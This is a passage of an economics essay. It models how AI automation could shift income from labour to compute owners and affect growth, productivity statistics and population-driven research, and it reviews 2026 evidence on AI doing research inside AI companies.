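work done = hours of human work + (compute used ÷ compute needed to replace one hour)

Restrepo assumes that software will eventually exist for every job and that total compute will grow without limit. For physical jobs, "compute" also includes energy, and computers control whatever machines the job needs. Some jobs, possibly including therapy, may take enormous amounts of compute. But he argues that few people would insist on a human therapist if an AI knew them perfectly and never got tired.

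Imagine an island that produces only delivered meals. Each meal takes an hour of cooking and an hour of driving, and the islanders work 100 hours a day in total. Without AI they produce 50 meals, and an hour's work earns half a meal. Then they acquire software that can replace an hour of cooking with 10 units of compute, or an hour of driving with 30.

AI starts with the cooking, because that frees the most human time per unit of compute, and the cooks become drivers. With 1,000 units, AI cooks 100 meals a day and people deliver all of them. Beyond that point, extra cooking is useless without extra driving, so AI has to do both, at 40 units per meal. An hour of human driving saves 30 units, which is worth three quarters of a meal. Output is then:

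meals = (compute + 30 × 100 hours) ÷ 40

| Compute | Meals a day | Meals paid to workers | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 3,000 | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| 27,000 | 750 | 75 | 10% |
| 297,000 | 7,500 | 75 | 1% |

Restrepo proves that production takes this additive form in any economy where doubling all human work and compute doubles output, provided that all work is essential:

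output = *A* × (compute + the compute that would replace all human work)

*A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces. People earn *A* times the compute needed to replace them in the most compute-intensive work they can do. Wages stay above zero because compute that drives a van can't do anything else at the same time. But wages stop rising while the income of compute's owners keeps growing, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

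Better software has the same effect as more compute. If both jobs on the island took half as much compute, *A* would double, hourly pay would stay at three quarters of a meal, and output would be the same as if the island had twice as many computers. Output growth therefore depends on the growth of effective compute, which includes gains in software as well as hardware.

Up to 1,000 units, AI does only the cooking and people do the driving, as the principle of comparative advantage suggests. Beyond that, AI also drives, which seems to contradict the principle. But if AI kept only to cooking, the islanders would have more food than people could deliver.

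Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too or each extra unit of it becomes enormously valuable. His examples include energy, logistics and science. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can grow without more of it, as may be true of crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. AI eventually does all bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but it may never take over some supplementary work.

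Supplementary jobs don't stop the labour share from falling. Suppose an AI concert as good as an hour of live music takes 200 units of compute on the island. The same compute could produce five meals, so a musician can't charge more than five meals an hour, however rich the islanders become.

In their *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute could replace athletes, because people watch sport partly for the human struggle. They show that growth could continue anyway if AI did enough of the other work. But then the labour share might not fall to zero. In his slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo replies that sport and art compete with AI entertainment, and that even a priceless art form would raise wages for only a few people. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because if people spent a tenth of their income on a few hundred human stars,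 the labour share would still be at least 10%.

### Slow growth after a fast transition

In Restrepo's additive economy, with a constant workforce:

growth of output = compute's share of income × growth of compute

If AI's share of output is 99%, output grows by about 2% a year when compute grows by 2%, and by about 30% when compute grows by 30%. An economy that has reached a near-total AI share can therefore still grow slowly. Output per hour would grow faster than output if people worked less.

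For compute's share of the island's output to rise from 50% to 99%, compute has to grow 99-fold and output 50-fold. That takes about 18 years if compute grows by 30% a year, but 232 years if it grows by 2%.

The real economy would start much further back. Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the research group Epoch AI counts AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. Each H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so these chips could match between 30,000 and 30 million brains. Matching eight billion people would take roughly 270 to 270,000 times as much compute. Reaching that level would take 6 to 14 years if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and at least 280 years if it grew 2% a year.

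AI may need far less compute than a brain for most jobs, and better software could make up for much of the shortfall in computing power. But effective compute would still have to grow quickly at some stage for AI's owners to receive nearly all income by 2122.

The transition could also be sudden. Restrepo finds that AI takes over work gradually and wages change smoothly if compute is scarce when the software arrives, but that employment and wages can change abruptly if compute is already plentiful. Suppose the island had 297,000 units of compute but no software for driving. People would deliver 100 meals a day and earn almost all the income, because cooking would cost next to nothing. When the driving software arrived, output would rise to 7,500 meals a day, the labour share would drop to 1%, and hourly pay would fall from one meal to three quarters of a meal.

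Growth is somewhat faster if AI also does scientific research. In that case, Restrepo finds:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1 ÷ β)

β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of productivity makes the next one eight times as hard, as Jones and Tonetti assume for ideas, β is 3, and compute growth of 2% gives output growth of 2.7%.

Growth doesn't explode in this version either, but only because Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate. Chips and data centres are products too, so a richer economy can build more of them. Thompson and colleagues want future models to explain the growth of compute instead of assuming it.

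### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which people choose how much to invest in machines of all kinds. Tasks differ in how much compute they need, and machines become able to do harder ones over time. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

| Scenario | Automation | Long-run growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
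| Business as usual | 1% of remaining human tasks a year | About 2% | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | 18% | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | 18% | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Not given | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The 18% comes from a simple formula:

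long-run growth = (yearly output per unit of capital − impatience − depreciation) ÷ 2

Korinek and Suh assume that $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year, that 10% of machines wear out each year, and that people want a 4% annual return for waiting to consume. Subtracting the 10% and the 4% from the 50% return leaves 36%. This is divided by two because people prefer steady consumption to a large increase later, which gives growth of 18% a year.

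To sustain growth of 18% a year, people have to invest 56% of output. If they invested only 24%, the economy would grow by 2% a year even though machines did everything. At 20%, the fraction in Jones and Tonetti's model, it wouldn't grow at all, because new machines would only replace worn-out ones. So if people invested little, growth could be slow even with nearly all income going to capital. But capital would return 40% a year after wear, so people would again probably invest more.

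Korinek and Suh's starting values also show that income can shift to capital without much growth. If machines could suddenly do every task, but there were no more of them than before, the labour share would fall from 66% to 18%, while output would rise by only 31%. Hourly pay would fall by 64%, because machines could do certain essential tasks that only people could do before.

Restrepo, by contrast, finds that workers as a group gain from AI. He compares the AI economy with one that has no compute, and assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. But workers today already benefit from machines that need people to run them. Because workers could lose that advantage, Thompson and colleagues doubt that they would benefit from moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

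Output equals total wages divided by the labour share, so the path of wages limits how slowly output can grow. The table starts from an American labour share of 54% in 2026 and holds hours constant.

| Labour share in 2122 | Average growth if hourly pay is unchanged | Average growth if hourly pay falls by 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 4.2% | 3.1% |

A labour share of 10% is easy to reconcile with slow growth, but if the share fell to 1% while output grew by only 1.6% a year, hourly pay would have to fall by more than 90%.

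### Whether capital's share would approach 100%

Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would push capital's share of income towards 100%. As long as production needs people, adding more capital eventually reduces the total income of its owners, for the same reason that very cheap AI work can earn a small share of income. Once production no longer needs people, machines remain useful as their number grows, so capital's share, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would keep rising.

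"Full automation" in this argument means that machines are abundant and can make a close substitute for every product, though people may still work. Trammell and Patel also argue that labour can't keep a fixed share of an ever-growing economy, because wages would have to rise forever and would eventually exceed the cost of replacing workers with machines, however high that cost was. This is persuasive for any job a machine could do at some price, but not for work that customers value because a person does it.

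Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a rising capital share need not approach 100%. Even if machines can easily replace people, each additional machine may earn a little less than the one before. Investors stop adding machines when the return no longer covers depreciation and the reward they require for waiting. Capital's share might then settle at 70% or 80%. If so, growth would be slow even with a large capital share, because only better technology could then raise output per person.

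Albrecht thinks fast progress in AI makes this outcome more likely, because new chips make old ones obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, the next machine must earn 33% of its price a year, no matter how many machines already exist.

This hurdle matters less than it seems. If chips lose value because the price of computing power falls by 30% a year, the same spending buys 43% more computing power each year, so compute would grow fast even if investment didn't. If chips stopped improving, they would lose value only through physical wear. Albrecht puts that at perhaps 5% a year, which would lower the hurdle to about 8%. The machines in Korinek and Suh's economy earn 50%, so that economy would still grow by 8% a year with depreciation of 30%.

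Restrepo's model shows that labour can keep some value even if machines are perfect substitutes for people, whereas Albrecht writes that it would become worthless. Compute can fully replace the island's drivers, yet with 3,000 units of it, workers still receive half of all income. Their share falls only as compute grows, so if compute stopped growing early, AI's owners would never receive nearly all income.

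### Current growth and how far it would have to fall

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. That is slower than in 2023, when Epoch AI put the rate at about sixfold. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

Useful capacity is growing faster still. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, imply that better software cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three or four each year. One of these estimates comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which also finds that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

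| | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 5 months |
| Software efficiency | About 3-fold | 8 months |
| Power needs of leading AI supercomputers | 2-fold | 1 year |
| Explosive growth, for comparison | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Slow growth, for comparison | 2% | 35 years |

For growth in chip sales to slow to 2% a year, their doubling time would have to lengthen from nine months to 35 years. Software gains would also have to stop.

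Computing power can't keep growing at its current pace until 2122. Restrepo cites an estimate that civilisation could eventually perform 10^54 operations a second. Starting from today's AI chips, growth of 2.5-fold a year would reach that limit in about 79 years. But growth could be much slower and still be explosive. At 30% a year, computing power would increase by about 11 orders of magnitude by 2122 and remain far below the limit.

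### What could hold compute growth down for decades

Effective compute grows when people spend more on chips, when each dollar buys more computing power, or when software uses that power better. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had the same effect on language models as 22,000 times more compute (about threefold a year), while hardware efficiency improved 45-fold (about 1.5-fold a year).

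Progress in both hardware and algorithms could slow down. Annual improvement in the performance of ordinary microprocessors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, as their components approached the size of atoms. Graphics chips, on which most AI runs, have kept improving for longer but have the same physical limits, and algorithms also have theoretical limits. If neither improved further, doubling computing power would double its cost.

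Even a severe slowdown in chip progress might not bring growth down to 2%. If chips improved by 4% a year and spending on them rose by 2%, compute would grow by about 6% a year. Growth of 2% therefore requires technical progress in computing to stop almost completely, or investment to fall.

AI uses tens of gigawatts of power, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The world generates roughly 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If AI's power use doubled every year from 30 gigawatts, it would exceed that total within seven years, so that pace must end soon. Longterm Wiki gives a projection of 945 terawatt-hours of electricity use by 2030, with growth of 15% a year.

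Compute can grow quickly even when power supply grows slowly, if performance per watt improves. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers rose 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025 while their power needs doubled each year, so performance per watt rose by about 25% a year. If that improvement continued and power supply grew by only 3% a year, compute would still grow by about 29% a year.

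**Materials and land.** Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as a mineral. As machines accumulate, each has less of it to work with, so returns fall until investment stops expanding the stock of machines. How much the economy can grow before that point depends on the share of income that goes to the resource's owners. The table below assumes that machines already do all the work, that they earn 50% a year at first, and that the stock stops growing when their return falls to 14%.

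| Resource owners' share of income | Highest possible capital share | Rise in output before growth stops | Average growth if this takes until 2122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95,000-fold | 13% |
| 30% | 70% | 20-fold | 3.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.6-fold | 1.3% |

A scarce resource can therefore slow growth and still leave AI with a large share of output, though not nearly all of it. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of output at about 5% today. They expect it to approach 100% if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, though it may stay low for a long time.

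**Chip production.** Chip shortages are more likely to last years than decades. Longterm Wiki lists advanced packaging (the step that joins chips together) and fast memory as tighter constraints than making the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply. In Korinek and Suh's model, the high profits from scarce compute attract enough investment to end the shortage.

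Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) cites a forecast that the largest American cloud companies will invest $650 billion in 2026, about 2% of US GDP. More than half of that may only replace obsolete hardware. Wachter and Wachter warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) that the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with this spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the big cloud companies' investment to exceed the cash from their operations within months.

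If AI investment kept doubling every year, it would exceed US GDP in under six years, so its growth has to slow. A financial crash could delay AI by several years, but it is a weaker reason to expect slow economic growth for a century, because AI that could do all work would earn enough to pay for its own expansion.

In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, Political Wire reported. Developers can usually build elsewhere, so local bans raise costs more than they limit the world's compute. National or international limits would matter more, and their effect on AI's share of output would depend on what they restricted.

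Laws that reserve jobs for people, such as judges and priests, would keep the labour share up. Limits on compute imposed after AI had taken over most work could instead leave AI with a large share of a slowly growing economy. The output lost to such limits would grow over time. When Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to protect wages, the loss is small at first but eventually approaches 100% of what the economy could have produced. Trammell and Patel point out that whichever country attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, so every government would be tempted to relax its limits before the others did.

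## Productivity when working hours and population fall

Labour productivity can grow much faster than output if people work less, because its growth is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of hours. Suppose that American output grows by 1.6% a year for a century while total hours of work fall by 80%. Hours then shrink by 1.6% a year, and productivity grows by about 3.2% a year, the rate that some of the Metaculus forecasters expected. After a century, output is 4.9 times as large, but output per hour is about 24 times as large because people work only a fifth of the hours.

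### Output per hour when hardly anyone works

According to Metaculus, productivity "may become uncorrelated" with the number of people and the hours they work. The forecasters probably meant total output, not output per hour. If machines make the same goods however long people work, total output no longer depends on hours, but output per hour still does, doubling whenever hours halve.

At present, output and hours worked usually move together. The forecasters noted that past recessions had only minor and brief effects on hourly productivity, which makes sense because someone who loses a job in a recession also stops producing. When a machine takes over the job, output continues without the worker's hours, so output per hour worked rises.

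In every row of the table below, American output grows by 1.6% a year for a century, starting from about $77 per hour of work.

| Fall in total hours | Output per hour after 100 years | Growth of output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $375 | 1.6% a year |
| 50% | $750 | 2.3% |
| 80% | $1,900 | 3.2% |
| 95% | $7,500 | 4.7% |
| 99% | $38,000 | 6.4% |
| 99.9% | $380,000 | 8.9% |

GDP is the same in every row. If the country's last paid worker were a judge who sat for one hour a year, output per hour would equal the whole of GDP, and it would double if she sat for only thirty minutes. Neither figure would measure how well the judge or the machines worked.

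Output per hour gradually loses its meaning as labour's share of income falls. While wages make up about half of income, hours measure one of the economy's main inputs. In an economy like the one Restrepo describes, where labour's share approaches zero, output per hour mostly reflects the number of machines per hour worked.

### What GDP per person and TFP would show

GDP per person avoids most of this problem, because people who stop working are still counted in the population. It shows how much each person could have if everyone shared output equally. Output per hour grows faster than GDP per person whenever hours per person fall, whether the population is growing or shrinking. The forecasters therefore did not need to compare falling hours with population growth when they predicted this faster growth for 2052.

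Total factor productivity (TFP) also remains useful, because it weights hours and capital by their shares of income. As labour's share falls, changes in hours affect TFP less. In the next table, output and capital both grow by 1.6% a year. The 54% labour share is the current figure for American business, and 10% represents an economy in which machines do most of the work.

| Change in hours and population | Output per hour | GDP per person | TFP, labour share 54% | TFP, labour share 10% |
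|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both constant | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Hours fall 80% in a century, population constant | 3.2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Both fall 1% a year | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

With a labour share of 54%, TFP growth roughly doubles when hours fall, as it should, because the economy is using far less of a valuable input. With a labour share of 10%, TFP growth is close to zero in every row. Output is growing because there are more machines, but they are hardly getting better. Labour productivity growth of 3.2% a year could therefore accompany either rapid or negligible technical progress, and TFP would help to distinguish the two.

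Both measures have gaps. GDP per person is the same whether people live comfortably on dividends from AI companies or a few owners keep everything, and it excludes the value of free time. It also rises when the population shrinks and output doesn't, as in the last row. TFP depends on how statisticians value machines. When a new chip does twice as much work, they count it as more capital for the firms that use it, and the improvement appears as TFP growth only in the industry that makes chips. So a bank that relies on rapidly improving AI could have almost no TFP growth of its own.

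### Hours, participation and population

An 80% fall in total hours worked in the United States would reverse a long rise. The average worker's hours fell from about 3,100 a year in 1870 to 1,760 in 2017, according to Our World in Data, a decline of almost 0.4% a year. But the number of workers grew faster than hours per worker fell, so total hours have more than doubled since 1950. Participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, rose from about 59% in the late 1940s to 67% in 2000 as more women took paid jobs. It has since fallen to about 62%, largely because the population has aged, and economists expect it to fall further if AI advances quickly.

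If hours per worker kept falling at the same rate, they would drop by about a third over the next century. For total hours to fall by 80% with a constant population, the share of adults with jobs would then have to fall from about 60% to 18%. Such a drop is hard to imagine without machines that can do most jobs. But if the population shrank by 1% a year, total hours could fall by 80% with 48% of adults still in work. Productivity growth of 3.2% could then come from slow output growth, a smaller population and a shorter working year, without a collapse in employment.

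The American population could plausibly shrink, but a decline of 1% a year is well beyond current projections for the next few decades. In January 2026, the US Congressional Budget Office projected that deaths would outnumber births from 2030, and that immigration would keep the population growing until 2056, when it would level off at about 364 million.

The United Nations' 2024 projections show the world's population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. The Metaculus forecasters expected it to pass 9 billion by 2052 but stay below the UN's figure, because faster economic growth would lower birth rates. Most expected it to return to 8 or 9 billion by 2122, close to today's 8.3 billion. If they are right, population will have little effect on the world's total working hours between now and then, and any large fall will have to come from people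 working less.

The range around this forecast runs from 500 million to 20 billion people. Forecasters at the upper end cited technological and economic advances. Some also expected much longer lives and thought most people might use artificial wombs to have children. Either change would make 2022 birth rates a poor guide to future population.

### How population growth produces ideas

People also matter to productivity because they invent things. Even an economy that needed no workers might stop improving without researchers. A smaller population raises output per hour if output stays the same, but it also slows the arrival of new ideas.

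Many economists use what they call semi-endogenous growth models. "Endogenous" means that growth comes from research done inside the model. The "semi" is there because long-run growth ultimately depends on population, which most of these models take as given. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses a simple version:

growth of ideas = constant × (number of people)^λ ÷ (stock of ideas)^β

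In this version everyone is a potential inventor. λ (lambda) is below one if people duplicate each other's work, and β (beta) means the same as in Restrepo's model.

Growth can be steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. Therefore:

long-run growth of ideas = (λ ÷ β) × population growth

In the simplest case, income per person grows at the same rate as ideas. With λ at one and β at three, population growth of 1% a year supports income growth of only 0.33%. American incomes have grown much faster than this, but probably for reasons that can't last. The blog post *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights a calculation in which temporary forces account for 1.7 points of the 2% annual growth since the 1950s. The share of people who do research, for example, can rise for decades but can't exceed 100%. The remaining 0.3 points are about what the formula gives for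 population growth of 1%.

The post also quotes Jones on the talented people who never became researchers because they grew up in poor parts of China or India, or because they were women in fields that kept women out. The gain from bringing such people into research would also be temporary, but it could raise growth for a long time even if the population stopped growing.

### A shrinking population

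Jones asks what happens when population growth turns negative. A country needs slightly more than two births per woman to keep its population constant without immigration. In the UN data Jones used, the fertility rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. In the UN's 2024 estimates, it had fallen to about 1.6 in the United States and 1.0 in China. At 1.6, each generation is about three quarters the size of the one before, so the population eventually shrinks by almost 1% a year.

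If the world's population shrinks at a constant rate, research dwindles while ideas keep getting harder to find, so income per person eventually levels off. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result. If growth starts at 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, income per person levels off at 1.6–1.9 times today's level, depending on λ and β. In an older kind of model, where ideas don't get harder to find, it levels off at 2.7 times today's level.

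Jones's formulas can also be used for a single century. The table uses λ = 1, β = 3 and initial growth of 1% a year.

| Population growth | Population after 100 years | Income per person after 100 years | Growth in year 100 | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 2.7 times | 1.8 times | 0.44% | Growth settles at 0.33% |
| None | Unchanged | 1.6 times | 0.25% | Income rises forever, ever more slowly |
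| −1% a year | 0.37 times | 1.4 times | 0.13% | Income levels off at 1.6 times |

Population makes a surprisingly small difference by 2122. The first row ends with seven times as many people as the last but only about 30% more income per person. Most of the slowdown within a century comes from ideas getting harder to find. None of these paths comes close to the 23-fold rise in output per hour that growth of 3.2% a year would bring.

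A single country can escape the problem for a while, because ideas cross borders. American productivity depends on the number of researchers in all the countries that produce new ideas. More machines per person would not solve the problem. Machines wear out by 3–5% a year or more, so factory owners would have to keep replacing them even as the population shrank, and machines per person would not grow indefinitely.

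In *The End of Economic Growth?*, a set of slides responding to Jones, Kortum (2022) is not sure it matters if the last million people on Earth are only 2.7 times richer than people today. At a decline of 1% a year, the population would take about 900 years to fall from 8 billion to one million, and few trends in family size have lasted that long. Jones mentions that this trend could reverse because groups that have many children, such as the ultra-Orthodox in Israel, with more than seven per woman in recent decades, make up a growing share of each new generation.

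Jones also finds that population and income can both grow forever if a society adopts the best possible policy on family size early enough. If it waits too long, even the best policy may leave it with a shrinking population and stagnant income.

### AI researchers

AI could break the link between population and ideas because people can build more computers without having more children. An AI system that can do a researcher's whole job counts as an additional person in Jones's formula.

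The formula also gives the amount of research needed to reach the forecasters' growth rate. With β at three, raising output per hour 23-fold through ideas alone, at a steady rate, takes about 23 × 23 × 23, or 12,000, times as much research. UNESCO counted the equivalent of almost nine million full-time researchers in 2018, so this would require over 100 billion, more than ten times the population forecasters expected in 2122. If machines replaced 80% of human hours, as in the example at the start, and ideas had to supply only the other 1.6% a year, research would have to grow 117-fold, which would still take about a billion researchers, or one person in eight.

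Even the larger increase would be easier to achieve with AI. Research effort would have to double about every seven years, whereas Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year. At that pace, capacity would grow 12,000-fold in just over six years. The pace can't last, and more agents are not the same as more researchers, but the forecasters' growth rate would require only a small fraction of that pace.

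But unless AI does all the essential parts of research, people will still limit how fast research moves. If a human has to approve every experiment, a million extra AI researchers will mostly add to the number of experiments awaiting approval.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines gradually take over tasks in research as well as in production. If human tasks dwindle but never disappear, long-run growth still depends on population growth as long as Φ, the strength of the feedback from output to research, is below one. Each percentage point of population growth adds a third of a point to long-run growth when Φ is 0.25, which matches Jones's figure, and 19 points when Φ is 0.95, the value in the slow simulation. If the population is constant, long-run growth is zero at either value.

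At a Φ of one or more, growth no longer needs a growing population. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation that connects Φ to data:

Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If people improve by 0.5% a year, σ is 0.3 and output grows by 3% a year, Φ reaches one when machines take over 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti put the actual rate at 1.7%, a figure that ChatGPT estimated. This is only 0.05 percentage points below the threshold, so a small error could change the conclusion about whether growth depends on population in the long run. At the computer industry's rate of about 4%, Φ is about two and long-run growth clearly doesn't depend on population.

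Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the population grows by 1% a year forever is also questionable. If the world's population did so, it would exceed 20 billion, the top of the forecasters' range, by 2122. With a population of 8 or 9 billion and a Φ below one, growth would speed up less than in the slow simulation.

### Evidence that AI is doing research

The leading AI companies began publishing figures on this in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by OpenAI's research staff. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than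 the staff's total working time.

Running time and spending both measure how much AI the staff use. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values that use at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. Neither running time nor spending measures how much research gets done, because an agent that runs all night on a failed experiment adds to both.

The completion rates in OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), come closer to measuring results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks that agents finished without human help:

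| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These rates cover only the tasks that researchers gave to agents. If researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, the rates will understate the progress. But the rates are little guide to work that researchers don't hand over, and in the September report high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents produced. Even if all research consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents finished 46% of them instantly, research would go only 1.85 times as fast, because people would have to do the rest. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. It also names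 computing power as a limit, since researchers need it to run experiments.

Anthropic measured how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of several statistics that would let the public follow AI development. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, meaning it did most of the task from general instructions while a person supervised, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous.

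This is a share of tasks, and as with any task share, Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making the whole process much faster if the other three quarters take most of the time. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. More than 90% of the work was already at the level of close collaboration or above, so a moderate improvement could move many tasks from collaborating to leading at once. A model is also not an impartial judge of its own contribution, even if a second copy does the rating.

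Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Of the three companies' results, Google's is the most directly relevant to growth because it concerns how fast the product improves.

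Less than two months later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means that AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. This is much weaker evidence than the October finding because Kavukcuoglu was giving an opinion in an interview, and executives have reasons to praise their products.

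Both statements could still be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory must do more and more research just to improve at a steady rate. AI could do much of that extra research and keep progress from slowing, without speeding it up.

All these figures come from AI research, much of which is writing code and running experiments on computers. A cancer researcher has to wait months to see whether a drug works in patients, and an engineer has to build a new kind of power station before anyone can test it. AI could therefore speed up its own development long before it speeds up the research that raises productivity in hospitals, in power stations and on building sites.

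## What the statistics show so far and what they miss

If AI has begun to raise productivity outside the companies that build it, national statistics should eventually show it. American output per hour has grown faster since 2023 than it did in the 2010s, but AI probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The statistics may also understate AI's effect, because real GDP gives little weight to products that become very cheap.

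### Productivity up to the third quarter of 2026

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output grew at the same rate, and hours did not change. But quarterly rates are erratic, and the first quarter's was only 0.8%. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity grew by 2.4%.

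For comparison, the table below includes averages from the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) and from Çakır Melek and Gallin, in *The Future of U.S. Productivity*, a study for the Kansas City Fed. (Both are regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.)

| Period | Growth of output per hour, per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–2009 | 2.5% | Çakır Melek and Gallin |
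| 1995–1999 | 2.8% | Çakır Melek and Gallin |
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | San Francisco Fed |
| 2010–2019 | 1.1% | Çakır Melek and Gallin |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | San Francisco Fed |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | BLS |

Recent growth is high compared with the 2010s, the slowest decade on record, but it only matches the average of the sixty years before that decade. It would have to rise by almost another percentage point, and stay there, to reach the 3.2% that some Metaculus forecasters expected.

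Total factor productivity (TFP) has been weaker. In the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series, output per hour grew by an average of 2.0% a year over the four quarters to the second quarter of 2026. TFP grew by 1.1%, close to the 1.2% that Jones and Tonetti report for 1950–2023. The bank also estimates how hard firms are using the workers and equipment they already have. If a restaurant's cooks were idle for half of each evening last year and are busy all evening now, it serves more meals per hour of work without any new technology. After the bank removes this effect, TFP fell by about 0.4% a year. The adjustment is rough and four quarters are a short period, but these figures show no sign of a technological boom.

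BLS calculates TFP separately, once a year. *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*, on the blog Wichita Liberty, gives the BLS figures as 1.5% for 2024 and 0.8% for 2025.

Economists at the Federal Reserve doubt that AI caused the recent improvement in labour productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far, and that the improvement probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Çakır Melek and Gallin suggest possible causes, including remote work and a rise in the number of new businesses. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, find no strong evidence of a new era, though they note that the evidence was similarly mixed early in the 1990s boom.

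The best evidence for an effect comes from the industries that use AI most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. But the sector produces only about a twentieth of GDP, so if AI added five percentage points a year to its productivity growth, national growth would rise by about a quarter of a point. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year to the third quarter.

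### AI's share of GDP in 2026

AI GDP, Korinek and McKelvey's measure of the value of AI services minus electricity and labour costs, was about 0.8% of American GDP in 2025. Other measures produce different figures.

Revenue is the easiest figure to find but the hardest to interpret. Carollo and colleagues report that the companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's total sales. But total sales count the same dollar more than once. If a customer pays $20 for an app, the app's maker pays $10 of that to a model developer, and the developer pays $6 to a cloud company, the three firms together report $36 of revenue from a $20 purchase.

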